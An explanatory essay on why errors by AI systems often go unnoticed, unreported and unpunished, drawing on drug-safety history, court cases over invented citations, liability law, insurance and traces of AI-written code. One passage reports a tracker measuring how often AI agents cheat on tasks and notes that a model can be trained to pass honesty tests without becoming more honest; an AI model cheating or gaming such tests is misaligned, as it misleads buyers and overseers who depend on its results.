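| Users report half of the errors they recognise, up from one in 20 | 10 days | 100 |
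| Better reporting and better linking together | 2.5 days | 25 |

Recognition is probably the hardest to improve, because it depends on what users already know. Reporting starts from the lowest level, and improving it may take only a button that sends the conversation to the supplier. The same button could improve linking by attaching the model's version and settings.

Medicine offers some evidence that reporting is easy to improve. The Scientist describes a system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that sent reports of side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) straight from doctors' electronic notes. Twenty-six clinicians who had filed no reports in the previous year filed 217 in five months. The system still relied on doctors to notice side effects and write them down.

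AI has few reporting systems of this kind. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, write that they know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI product and combines them to evaluate it. They note that the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts, so users publicised it without a formal system. Users would not publicise a fault in this way if it affected few people and made for dull posts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI, modelled partly on medicine.

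### Harm that no single case reveals

Better reporting does little to reveal diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people or cases that no single one shows it clearly. Suppose 5% of borrowers miss a loan payment in a given year, and following an AI budgeting assistant's advice raises this to 10%. A borrower who misses a payment can't tell whether they would have missed it without the advice. The harm shows up only when someone compares people who used the assistant with similar people who didn't.

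Researchers usually design such a comparison to have a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power). If the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups are *a* and *b*, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)^2.

Detecting a rise in missed payments from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1% takes about 750,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required. The smaller rise also harms more people before anyone can detect it. The larger rise causes about 22 extra missed payments among 430 users, while the smaller one causes about 750 among 750,000.

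Even a sample that large may not settle the question. If people who choose the assistant were already slightly worse with money, that could easily account for a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for it. If nearly everyone uses the assistant, there may be nobody left to compare them with.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a certain disease, which the patient turns out not to have. The device may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and nobody would discover this from reports about individual patients.

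### Consequences that take years

If an error's consequences take two years to appear, even perfect users and perfect reporting can't reveal it sooner unless someone checks the work itself. If use stays constant, the AI system produces 24 months' worth of output before the first consequence appears. If use doubles every six months, it produces about 130 months' worth at the starting rate. With the same growth and a three-year delay, it produces about 545 months' worth.

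More than half of the 130 months' worth of wrong outputs comes from the last six months, so exposing the error six months earlier would prevent them. Fixing the error when the first consequence appears prevents new wrong outputs, but the consequences of the existing ones will keep appearing for another two years.

Doubling every six months is a realistic pace for some AI use. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Between February and August 2026, the amount of text that models processed rose 2.8-fold for human users and 14-fold for AI agents. These figures come from a single platform, and the 14-fold rise overstates the growth in finished work because more than 85% of the text agents process is text they have already seen.

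### What a clean record is worth

A supplier that hears of no errors can't conclude that there are none. If *n* outputs contain no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the error rate, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 flawless answers are consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong answers a day at 100,000 uses a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 flawless answers.

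Drug researchers use the rule when a suspected side effect never occurs in a trial. It assumes they would have noticed the side effect, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they haven't been burgled, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

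If only one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a usable complaint, 100,000 uses without a complaint are no better evidence of accuracy than 100 carefully checked answers without a mistake. In both cases, the error rate could be as high as 3%.

This makes random checks look worthwhile. If experts checked 100 randomly chosen answers a day and caught every mistake, they would find the one-in-10,000 error after 100 days on average, as quickly as relying on reports from the system's entire user base. The rule doesn't help with diffuse harm like the missed payments, because some bad outcomes would happen anyway and someone has to determine whether there are more than there would otherwise be.

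### Why known detection lags look short

Studies of errors can include only errors that somebody has found. This makes detection seem faster than it is, because a study is much more likely to include an error that takes a day to find than one that takes three years.

Growth in use makes the bias worse. Suppose people find half of a system's errors after one month and half after 24 months, so the true average lag is 12.5 months. If use has been doubling every six months for several years, the errors found today after 24 months date from a time when use was a sixteenth of its present level. About 93% of the errors found this month will have taken only one month to find, and the average lag for all errors found this month will be only 2.5 months.

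Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, when infected people with long incubation periods haven't fallen ill yet. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of COVID-19 in early 2020. The estimated average incubation period rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after the researchers corrected for the missing cases. The correction also raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected average delay can be up to 50% too short.

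This correction would be harder to make for AI errors. Epidemiologists can eventually follow infected people long enough to see nearly all incubation periods, but some AI errors may never surface, and nobody knows how many.

The lags in Wu's personal-assistant system have this bias, and medical devices provide a larger example. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. The median excludes the other 860 devices, which may be sound or may have faults that nobody had found when the data ended in August 2024. A device approved in January 2024 couldn't have had a lag of 458 days by then.

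### What happened with Vioxx

Drug safety researchers have dealt with rare, delayed and thinly spread harm for decades, and have measured how much of it goes unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects found by intensive monitoring with those reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the figure was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that is hard to overlook, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national monitoring programme.

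A reporting rate of 6% is still far higher than the one in 1,000 assumed for the AI system. But much of this research concerns reactions that doctors already knew or suspected a drug could cause. Doctors are much less likely to report a harm that nobody has connected with the drug.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused this kind of harm. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States alone.

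Yet a Merck executive said on the day of the withdrawal that the worldwide reporting system had turned up nothing of concern, according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004). Steven Galson of the FDA said heart disease is so common that it is "almost impossible" to separate the cases due to a drug from the rest. A doctor whose elderly arthritis patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

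Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects. The first report linking rofecoxib to a heart attack arrived in late 2003, but the reports didn't cross a standard warning threshold until the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, 93% of which concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. Publicity about the harm seems to have prompted the reports that should have exposed it.

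Patadia and colleagues searched for only three diagnostic terms, so they may have missed earlier reports that used other terms. By the end of 2001, reports in France showed an unusual number of clotting problems among rofecoxib users. Closer analysis of the reports might therefore have helped to find the problem sooner.

### How trials and health records made up for weak reports

The evidence that ended sales came from a trial of 2,586 patients. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting-related events among patients on rofecoxib and 26 among those on a placebo. The trial revealed the risk when reports from millions of users had not, because researchers had assigned the drug at random. This made the two groups otherwise similar, so the drug was the likely reason for the difference.

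A trial doesn't help if people misread its results. An earlier trial, in 2000, found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, another painkiller. The prevailing explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added a warning to rofecoxib's label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale for more than two years after that.

Routine health records could also have provided a warning, because hospitals and doctors record heart attacks whether or not they suspect a drug. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in European records from as early as the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on British records. One compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients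 who hadn't, and would have revealed the risk after rofecoxib had been on the market for three years. The other compared patients' use of rofecoxib just before the event with their own earlier use, and would have revealed the risk after two years.

All this research was done in hindsight, by researchers who knew which drug and which harm to look for. Someone who tested 1,000 harmless drugs against 100 outcomes at the 5% significance level would expect 5,000 false alarms. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, another study that looked for the rofecoxib signal in patient data, warns of this problem. Researchers also often wait six months to a year for access to new records.

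### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A heart attack leaves a medical record, and a prescription shows who took the drug. Many harms AI might do leave neither record. No register lists the people who signed a worse lease than they could have had, or shows which of them asked a chatbot first. A supplier may also replace an AI model several times before the effects of the first version appear, whereas a drug remains the same chemical for as long as it is sold.

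Even in medicine, the reporting system works poorly for AI. Babic and colleagues found 943 FDA reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Those products may be worse than the rest, or their makers may be more diligent about reporting. Without knowing how often people use each device, nobody can calculate its error rate. Nearly a third of the reports didn't give the date of the event.

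In other respects, AI is easier to study than a drug. A supplier can put the same 100,000 questions to two versions of a model and have experts compare a sample of the answers, without putting anyone at risk, whereas nobody can observe the same patient's life both with and without rofecoxib. The supplier can also assign users to different versions at random, as in a drug trial. But to detect delayed or thinly spread harm, it would have to find out what happened to those users afterwards, such as whether they missed a loan payment.

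## Whether courts, customers and insurers make errors costly

An AI supplier has little reason to pay for follow-up studies of its users unless errors cost it money. In court, the opposing lawyers already have a reason to look for errors, because their client pays them to check and they can discredit a brief by showing that it relies on an invented case. Looking up a case is also easier than most expert checking, because court decisions are largely public and a search can often show within minutes whether one exists. Feedback should therefore work about as well in court as anywhere outside software.

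### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

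The fall may be smaller than it looks. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, and Charlotin has had the least time to find the newest decisions. Better models are a plausible cause, but progress hasn't been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were more obscure, which makes them slower to check.

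Errors may also be moving to places where a quick search won't find them. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of 2,203 matters in a public tracker involved a real authority cited for a proposition it doesn't support. A checker has to read the case to discover that. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, GPT-5 with search tools caught 83.2% of the misdescribed cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would still have had a lot to check.

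Nobody knows how many false citations get through. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and nearly always the court must have found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts probably miss many false citations and don't mention many of those they spot. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

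### Who finds them

The database doesn't record who noticed an error or how long that took, so the only evidence is from individual cases. In some of them the opponent caught the error, as the theory predicts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the airline's lawyers told the court two weeks after the other side filed its brief that they couldn't find several of the cited cases. Courts have started to make lawyers who file false citations pay the opponents who find them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their false citations.

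In other cases the opponent missed the errors. A California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in one opening brief were fabricated, according to WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The opposing lawyers learned of the problem only after the court had acted on it, and the court refused to award them anything.

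Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a lawyer who cited two nonexistent cases in a brief. Opposing counsel also failed to catch them. The lawyer had cited the cases for a legal standard that neither side disputed. Opponents have little reason to look up the authority for a point they accept, so some statements go unchecked even in court.

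Opposing counsel also has no reason to correct an error that helps their own client. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) warns that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client. If an AI-written brief leaves out the client's best argument, the other side will say nothing. The client loses and may well conclude that the case was weak.

### What a false citation costs

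Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database's October 2026 version. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of 250 reviewed matters in Canada ended with a warning or no recorded sanction, though most of those involved people representing themselves.

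A $3,000 penalty is a weak incentive if courts rarely impose it. If one unchecked brief in 100 leads to a penalty, a lawyer who skips an hour of checking to do work billed at $300 an hour gains $300 and adds only $30 in expected penalties. Reputational damage probably hurts a lawyer more than the fine, but people who represent themselves have no professional reputation to protect, and they account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries.

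The client may lose nothing even when a court catches the errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught false quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the motion. That seems right if the legal argument was sound, but it also means that winning a motion is weak evidence that the brief was accurate.

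### Invented authorities in judges' orders

Some false citations have also got past judges. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, as winning lawyers in American courts often do. The order relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife appealed and pointed them out, and the lawyer responded with a brief containing more false cases. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. If the wife had been unable to afford an appeal, the order would probably have stood.

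Two federal judges withdrew their own orders in the summer of 2025. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused on 30 June to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter to Neals from Grassley (2025), the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the company's lawyers reported on 22 July that the decision contained false quotations and misstated case outcomes. Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that the court had withdrawn the decision as soon as it learned of the errors. A corrected opinion in late August reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

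The other case took much longer to correct. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes in public education. The order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. The state's lawyers asked about the order two days later, and Wingate replaced it the next day. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the court had posted an early draft by mistake.

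The replacement also cited a nonexistent case. The news site Mississippi Today reported this within five days, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) noted that week. Wingate still incorporated the replacement into a longer-lasting injunction in August. The invented citation came to light in the appeals court only when the lawyers argued the appeal, according to the court's opinion, which Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes.

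The Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court cancelled the injunction in October 2026 and ordered the case moved to another judge. The appeals judges also objected strongly to Wingate's legal reasoning, so the injunction might have been cancelled even without the invented case. Still, the invented case remained part of the basis for the injunction for more than a year, although journalists had exposed it within days.

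These errors came out because the losing side had lawyers or because reporters were interested. A Texas federal court warned that citation errors in a less closely contested case may "persist undetected, potentially leading to an outcome unsupported by law", according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

### Suing over an AI's mistake

False citations reach a judge because someone files them in court, but most other AI errors reach a court only if the person harmed brings a claim. In an ordinary negligence claim, that person has to prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant acted carelessly, that the carelessness caused a loss, and how large the loss was. A claimant with a 70% chance of proving each one, independently of the others, has about a 24% chance of winning.

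In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discounted bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Moffatt had unusually good evidence, including a screenshot and the airline's admission in February 2023 that the chatbot had used misleading words. Air Canada still refused the refund and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

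Another customer who got the same answer, didn't keep it and accepted the refusal would have had a much weaker case. The tribunal's decision attracted worldwide attention, but the award itself was far too small to make an airline test its chatbot.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation but couldn't show a loss. In 2023 ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and never published it, so it did Walters no harm he could sue over. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. It also found that Walters had proved neither fault nor damages.

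In *Mobley v. Workday*, it is hard to find out what the software did. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, and got none of them. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. A federal court in California allowed the case to continue in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, more than two years after Mobley sued, the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

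### Why most errors never reach a court

Most losses are too small to sue over. If a case costs $20,000 to bring, the chance of winning is 50% and the winner can't recover costs, suing makes financial sense only for a loss above $40,000. An AI system could cost a million people $100 each, or $100 million in total, without giving any of them a reason to sue alone. They could bring a class action, but the contracts people accept when they sign up for a service often rule this out.

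Thinly spread harm is also hard to sue over, because a civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. In the earlier example, an AI budgeting assistant raised the share of borrowers who miss a payment from 5% to 10%. Half of its users who missed a payment would have done so anyway, so without other evidence each of them has a 50% chance of being a victim, just short of the standard. If the assistant had raised the rate only to 5.1%, the chance would be about 2%. Every claim could fail even if a study had proved that the assistant harmed hundreds of people.

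Settlements keep other errors out of sight. When a company pays a customer for silence before anyone files a claim, competitors and other customers with the same problem don't learn of the error. Settling can still make the error expensive for the company and give it a reason to fix the system. The public learned that Meta's AI had falsely linked the activist Robby Starbuck to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol because he sued before Meta settled with him in August 2025.

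Victims may also not know that an AI was involved, or which one. Even when courts caught lawyers with false citations, Vaquill found the AI tool named in only 117 of 587 entries in the database. Logs can sometimes show this, but the defendant usually holds them.

### What changes under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

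It helps claimants mainly through disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if the claimant shows either that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

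The second kind of help is for technically complex cases. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, even with the disclosed evidence, showing that this is likely can be enough. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The directive should make some concealed faults much more expensive. A patient injured by an AI medical device could obtain test results that they could never have produced themselves. But the patient must first suspect the device, so the directive doesn't help people who don't know that anything went wrong.

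It also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count on their own, and businesses can't claim at all. It would therefore not cover Moffatt's airfare, Walters's reputation or Mobley's job applications, nor would it cover most wrong invoices, bad financial advice and faulty business reports.

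Even when the directive covers a type of loss, a claim may fail because the preamble says that information isn't a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is defective software or just a source of bad information. National laws may cover what the directive leaves out, but they usually don't give claimants the same help with proof. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

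### When buyers can't judge what they bought

Customers can punish a supplier by leaving, but how well this works depends on how well they can judge quality. Economists distinguish goods whose quality a buyer can judge before buying, such as the colour of a shirt, from those a buyer can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added what economists now call credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them.

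Darby and Karni's example was the removal of an appendix, after which a patient has much the same experience whether or not the appendix was diseased. Similarly, a driver whose car now runs well can't tell whether it needed all the new parts. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, they argued that competition wouldn't eliminate this kind of cheating, because at some point catching more of it costs more than it saves. Reputation and long relationships with customers can limit it, but only if customers sometimes find out they were cheated.

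The same logic applies even when an AI supplier intends no fraud. Suppose one AI service gets 2% of tasks wrong, another gets 4% wrong, and a buyer notices one error in 20. After 500 tasks, the better service has made about ten errors and the worse one about 20, but the buyer has a 61% chance of having noticed none from the better service and a 37% chance of having noticed none from the worse one. Many buyers would reasonably conclude that both are excellent and choose the cheaper one, so a supplier that had spent heavily to halve its errors would gain little.

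Stock counting is much easier to judge. Starbucks withdrew an AI tool for counting stock in its shops. Employees scanned the shelves with a tablet, and anyone who doubted the result could count the cartons. A persistent miscount could also leave a shop without milk. The optimists' argument is strongest for this kind of product, yet Starbucks, a large company with good reason to want accurate counts, kept the tool for nine months.

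In a survey by Sinch, 74% of enterprises said they had rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. Sinch sells communications services to businesses and benefits if they think agents are difficult to deploy without help, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion. If the figure is even roughly right, companies often abandon AI systems that disappoint them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a company can roll back an agent only for problems it knows about, such as rude replies, high costs or a flood of complaints. It could easily keep an agent that politely gave one customer in 200 the wrong refund deadline.

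### What insurers can and can't price

Insurers might be well placed to fill this gap. An insurer that covers thousands of companies sees more failures than any one of them, and it loses money if it underestimates the risk. If it charged careless companies more, they would have a reason to improve before anyone sued them.

So far, many insurers seem to prefer to avoid the risk of AI errors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026.

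Insurers may have adopted the exclusions because they don't know how common AI errors are, so the exclusions don't necessarily mean that the errors are common. Insurers also have reason to fear AI because one fault can affect many customers at once. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year, the expected total loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total will usually be within about $2 million of that. If all the companies depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. An insurer could refuse to cover these companies even if it thought the model was very reliable.

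An insurance exclusion usefully makes a company pay for its own mistakes, but only for those that lead to a claim. Insurance prices also reflect only those mistakes. If 5% of insured companies each cause $100,000 of harm a year but only one in five of those cases comes to light, claims average $1,000 per company while the harm averages $5,000. A premium based on past claims might be an accurate forecast of what the insurer will pay, but it would be far too low to reflect the harm, so cheap insurance is poor evidence that a system makes few errors.

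Some specialist insurers use evidence beyond past claims. Armilla, which began offering cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and can pay out if the model later performs much worse. For example, a client might have a claim if its chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Someone would have to measure that accuracy, which most customers never do. The cover also would not help with errors the chatbot had made at the same rate from the beginning.

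### Tests that buyers can compare

Published tests can give buyers the same kind of information without an insurance policy. A tester who sets the task knows what a proper solution looks like and can look for faults that an ordinary customer would miss. Gray Swan's tracker, which went public in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat, with rates from under 1% to double digits depending on the model.

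A buyer would struggle to discover that difference by using the models. Someone who gave 50 similar tasks to a model that cheats 10% of the time, and had a 5% chance of noticing each cheat, would have a 78% chance of noticing none. The tracker lets buyers compare models before paying for any of them, and it gives a developer with a bad score a commercial reason to improve even if no one complains.

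A developer could raise a model's score on an honesty test by training it on similar scenarios without making it more honest elsewhere, so the tester has to keep changing the scenarios. Even a model that never cheats can still be wrong about the notice period in a lease. A buyer who wants to know how often that happens needs a test on leases, marked by someone who knows tenancy law.

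## Whether labels, disclosure and logs make errors traceable to AI

Someone who receives a wrong answer needs to know where it came from before they can avoid the tool that produced it, complain to its supplier or sue. Tracing it means answering three separate questions: whether an AI was involved, which system produced the output and from what input, and whether the output caused the harm.

Suppose a hospital sends a patient home with a letter that lists the wrong dose of a drug, and the patient becomes ill. A note on the letter could reveal that software drafted it, and a log could show which version of which model wrote "50 mg" after the doctor said "15". But it would take medical evidence to establish that the letter did any harm, because the pharmacist may have corrected the dose or the patient may have become ill for another reason. In the West Midlands Police case, it took until January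 to establish that Copilot had invented the football match, and it is still unclear how much AI errors contributed to the ban on supporters.

The note and the log are provenance records, which are labels, logs or metadata entries that show whether and how an AI helped make something. Different records help answer different questions.

| Record | Was AI involved? | Which system and input? | Did the output cause the harm? |
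|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the finished work | Yes, if its maker was honest | Rarely | No |
| AI tool's signature on a code change | Yes | Usually the tool, but not its instructions | No |
| Full log of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | No, though it can show what someone received before acting |
| Incident report | Usually | Sometimes | Only in the reporter's opinion |

These records mainly help people trace an error they already suspect and find others like it. They also make random checks easier, because a hospital that knows which letters the AI drafted can review a sample of them. But the records alone don't show that an output is wrong. The log entry for a wrong dose looks like any other until someone compares it with what the doctor said.

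### Four kinds of trace in software

The best measurements of attribution come from software development, because version-control systems record every change and who submitted it. Khosravani and Mockus, who compared how often developers revert AI and human commits, also counted four kinds of trace that AI tools leave in these records and checked samples by hand to see how many were genuine.

| Trace | How it arises | Genuine in the latest sample |
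|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The tool submits changes under its own name | 100% |
| Message signature | The tool adds a line to the description of the change, such as one naming Claude as co-author | 90.5% |
| Author-name tag | The developer's name carries a suffix such as "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | The project contains settings or instructions for an AI tool | 92.0% |

A genuine configuration file shows only that someone prepared the project for the tool, so it is weaker evidence than the 92% suggests. Of the 21,078 projects with such a file for Claude, 63.6% also had at least one change with Claude's signature. The others may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or may not have used it at all. Even when a project clearly uses an AI tool, the file doesn't show which lines the tool wrote.

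The number of AI commits researchers find depends heavily on which traces they look for. In data up to late 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining bot accounts with message signatures. Only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, could be found from bot accounts alone. A researcher who relied on bot accounts would have ranked Claude Code fifth among AI coding tools instead of second. Even the combined count is a minimum, because it misses any commits without a trace, and nobody knows how many there are.

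Whether a commit names the AI tool also depends on how the change enters the project. A separate dataset contained 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its signature. Developers often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the tool's name. Claude Code, by contrast, had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits, because people mostly use it to commit changes directly.

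Khosravani and Mockus want a standard way to record AI involvement in each commit, similar to the line many projects already use to certify that a contributor has the right to submit the code. That would make the first question much easier to answer if developers left the line in place.

### Looking for AI code without a signature

Claude Code and Cursor add a signature to commits, but developers can replace Claude Code's with any text and turn Cursor's off. Microsoft changed the default setting for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases of Visual Studio Code. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether software could recognise AI commits from their content.

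One study collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the AI signatures and trained several detectors. Given one AI commit and one human commit chosen at random, the best detector rated the AI commit as more likely to be AI about 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the commits came from AI agents, so even with a fairly low rate of false alarms, only a third of the commits it flagged were AI commits. In 1,000 typical commits, it would find about 29 of the 59 from agents and wrongly flag about 59 human ones.

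The detectors had mostly learned that AI tools write long descriptions. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message in the same projects. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the best detector put Claude Code and human commits in the right order only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could probably hide Claude's involvement by deleting the signature and shortening the message.

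Detectors also did poorly on tools that were missing from their training data. When Claude Code was left out, the otherwise best detector did barely better than guessing on Claude Code's commits, while another put about 70% of the pairs in the right order.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much higher score of 97.2%, on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. The task was to identify which of five AI agents, including Codex and Copilot, had submitted a pull request. Choosing among five known agents is much easier than picking out a few AI changes from thousands of human ones. The result suggests that investigators who know an agent wrote something may be able to tell which one, but it doesn't help much if they aren't sure an AI was involved.

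### From a security flaw back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab uses its public tracker, Vibe Security Radar, to look for security flaws that AI coding tools introduced. The lab starts with flaws that people have already found. It collects public notices of them, called advisories, and processes each in four main steps.

1. Find the commit that fixed the flaw.
2. Use the project's history to find the earlier commits that wrote the faulty lines.
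3. Check those commits for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model study the flaw and judge whether the signed commit introduced it or merely changed the same file.

The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the lab had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by 20 March 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026) reports that 14 were critical and 25 were high-severity. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March.

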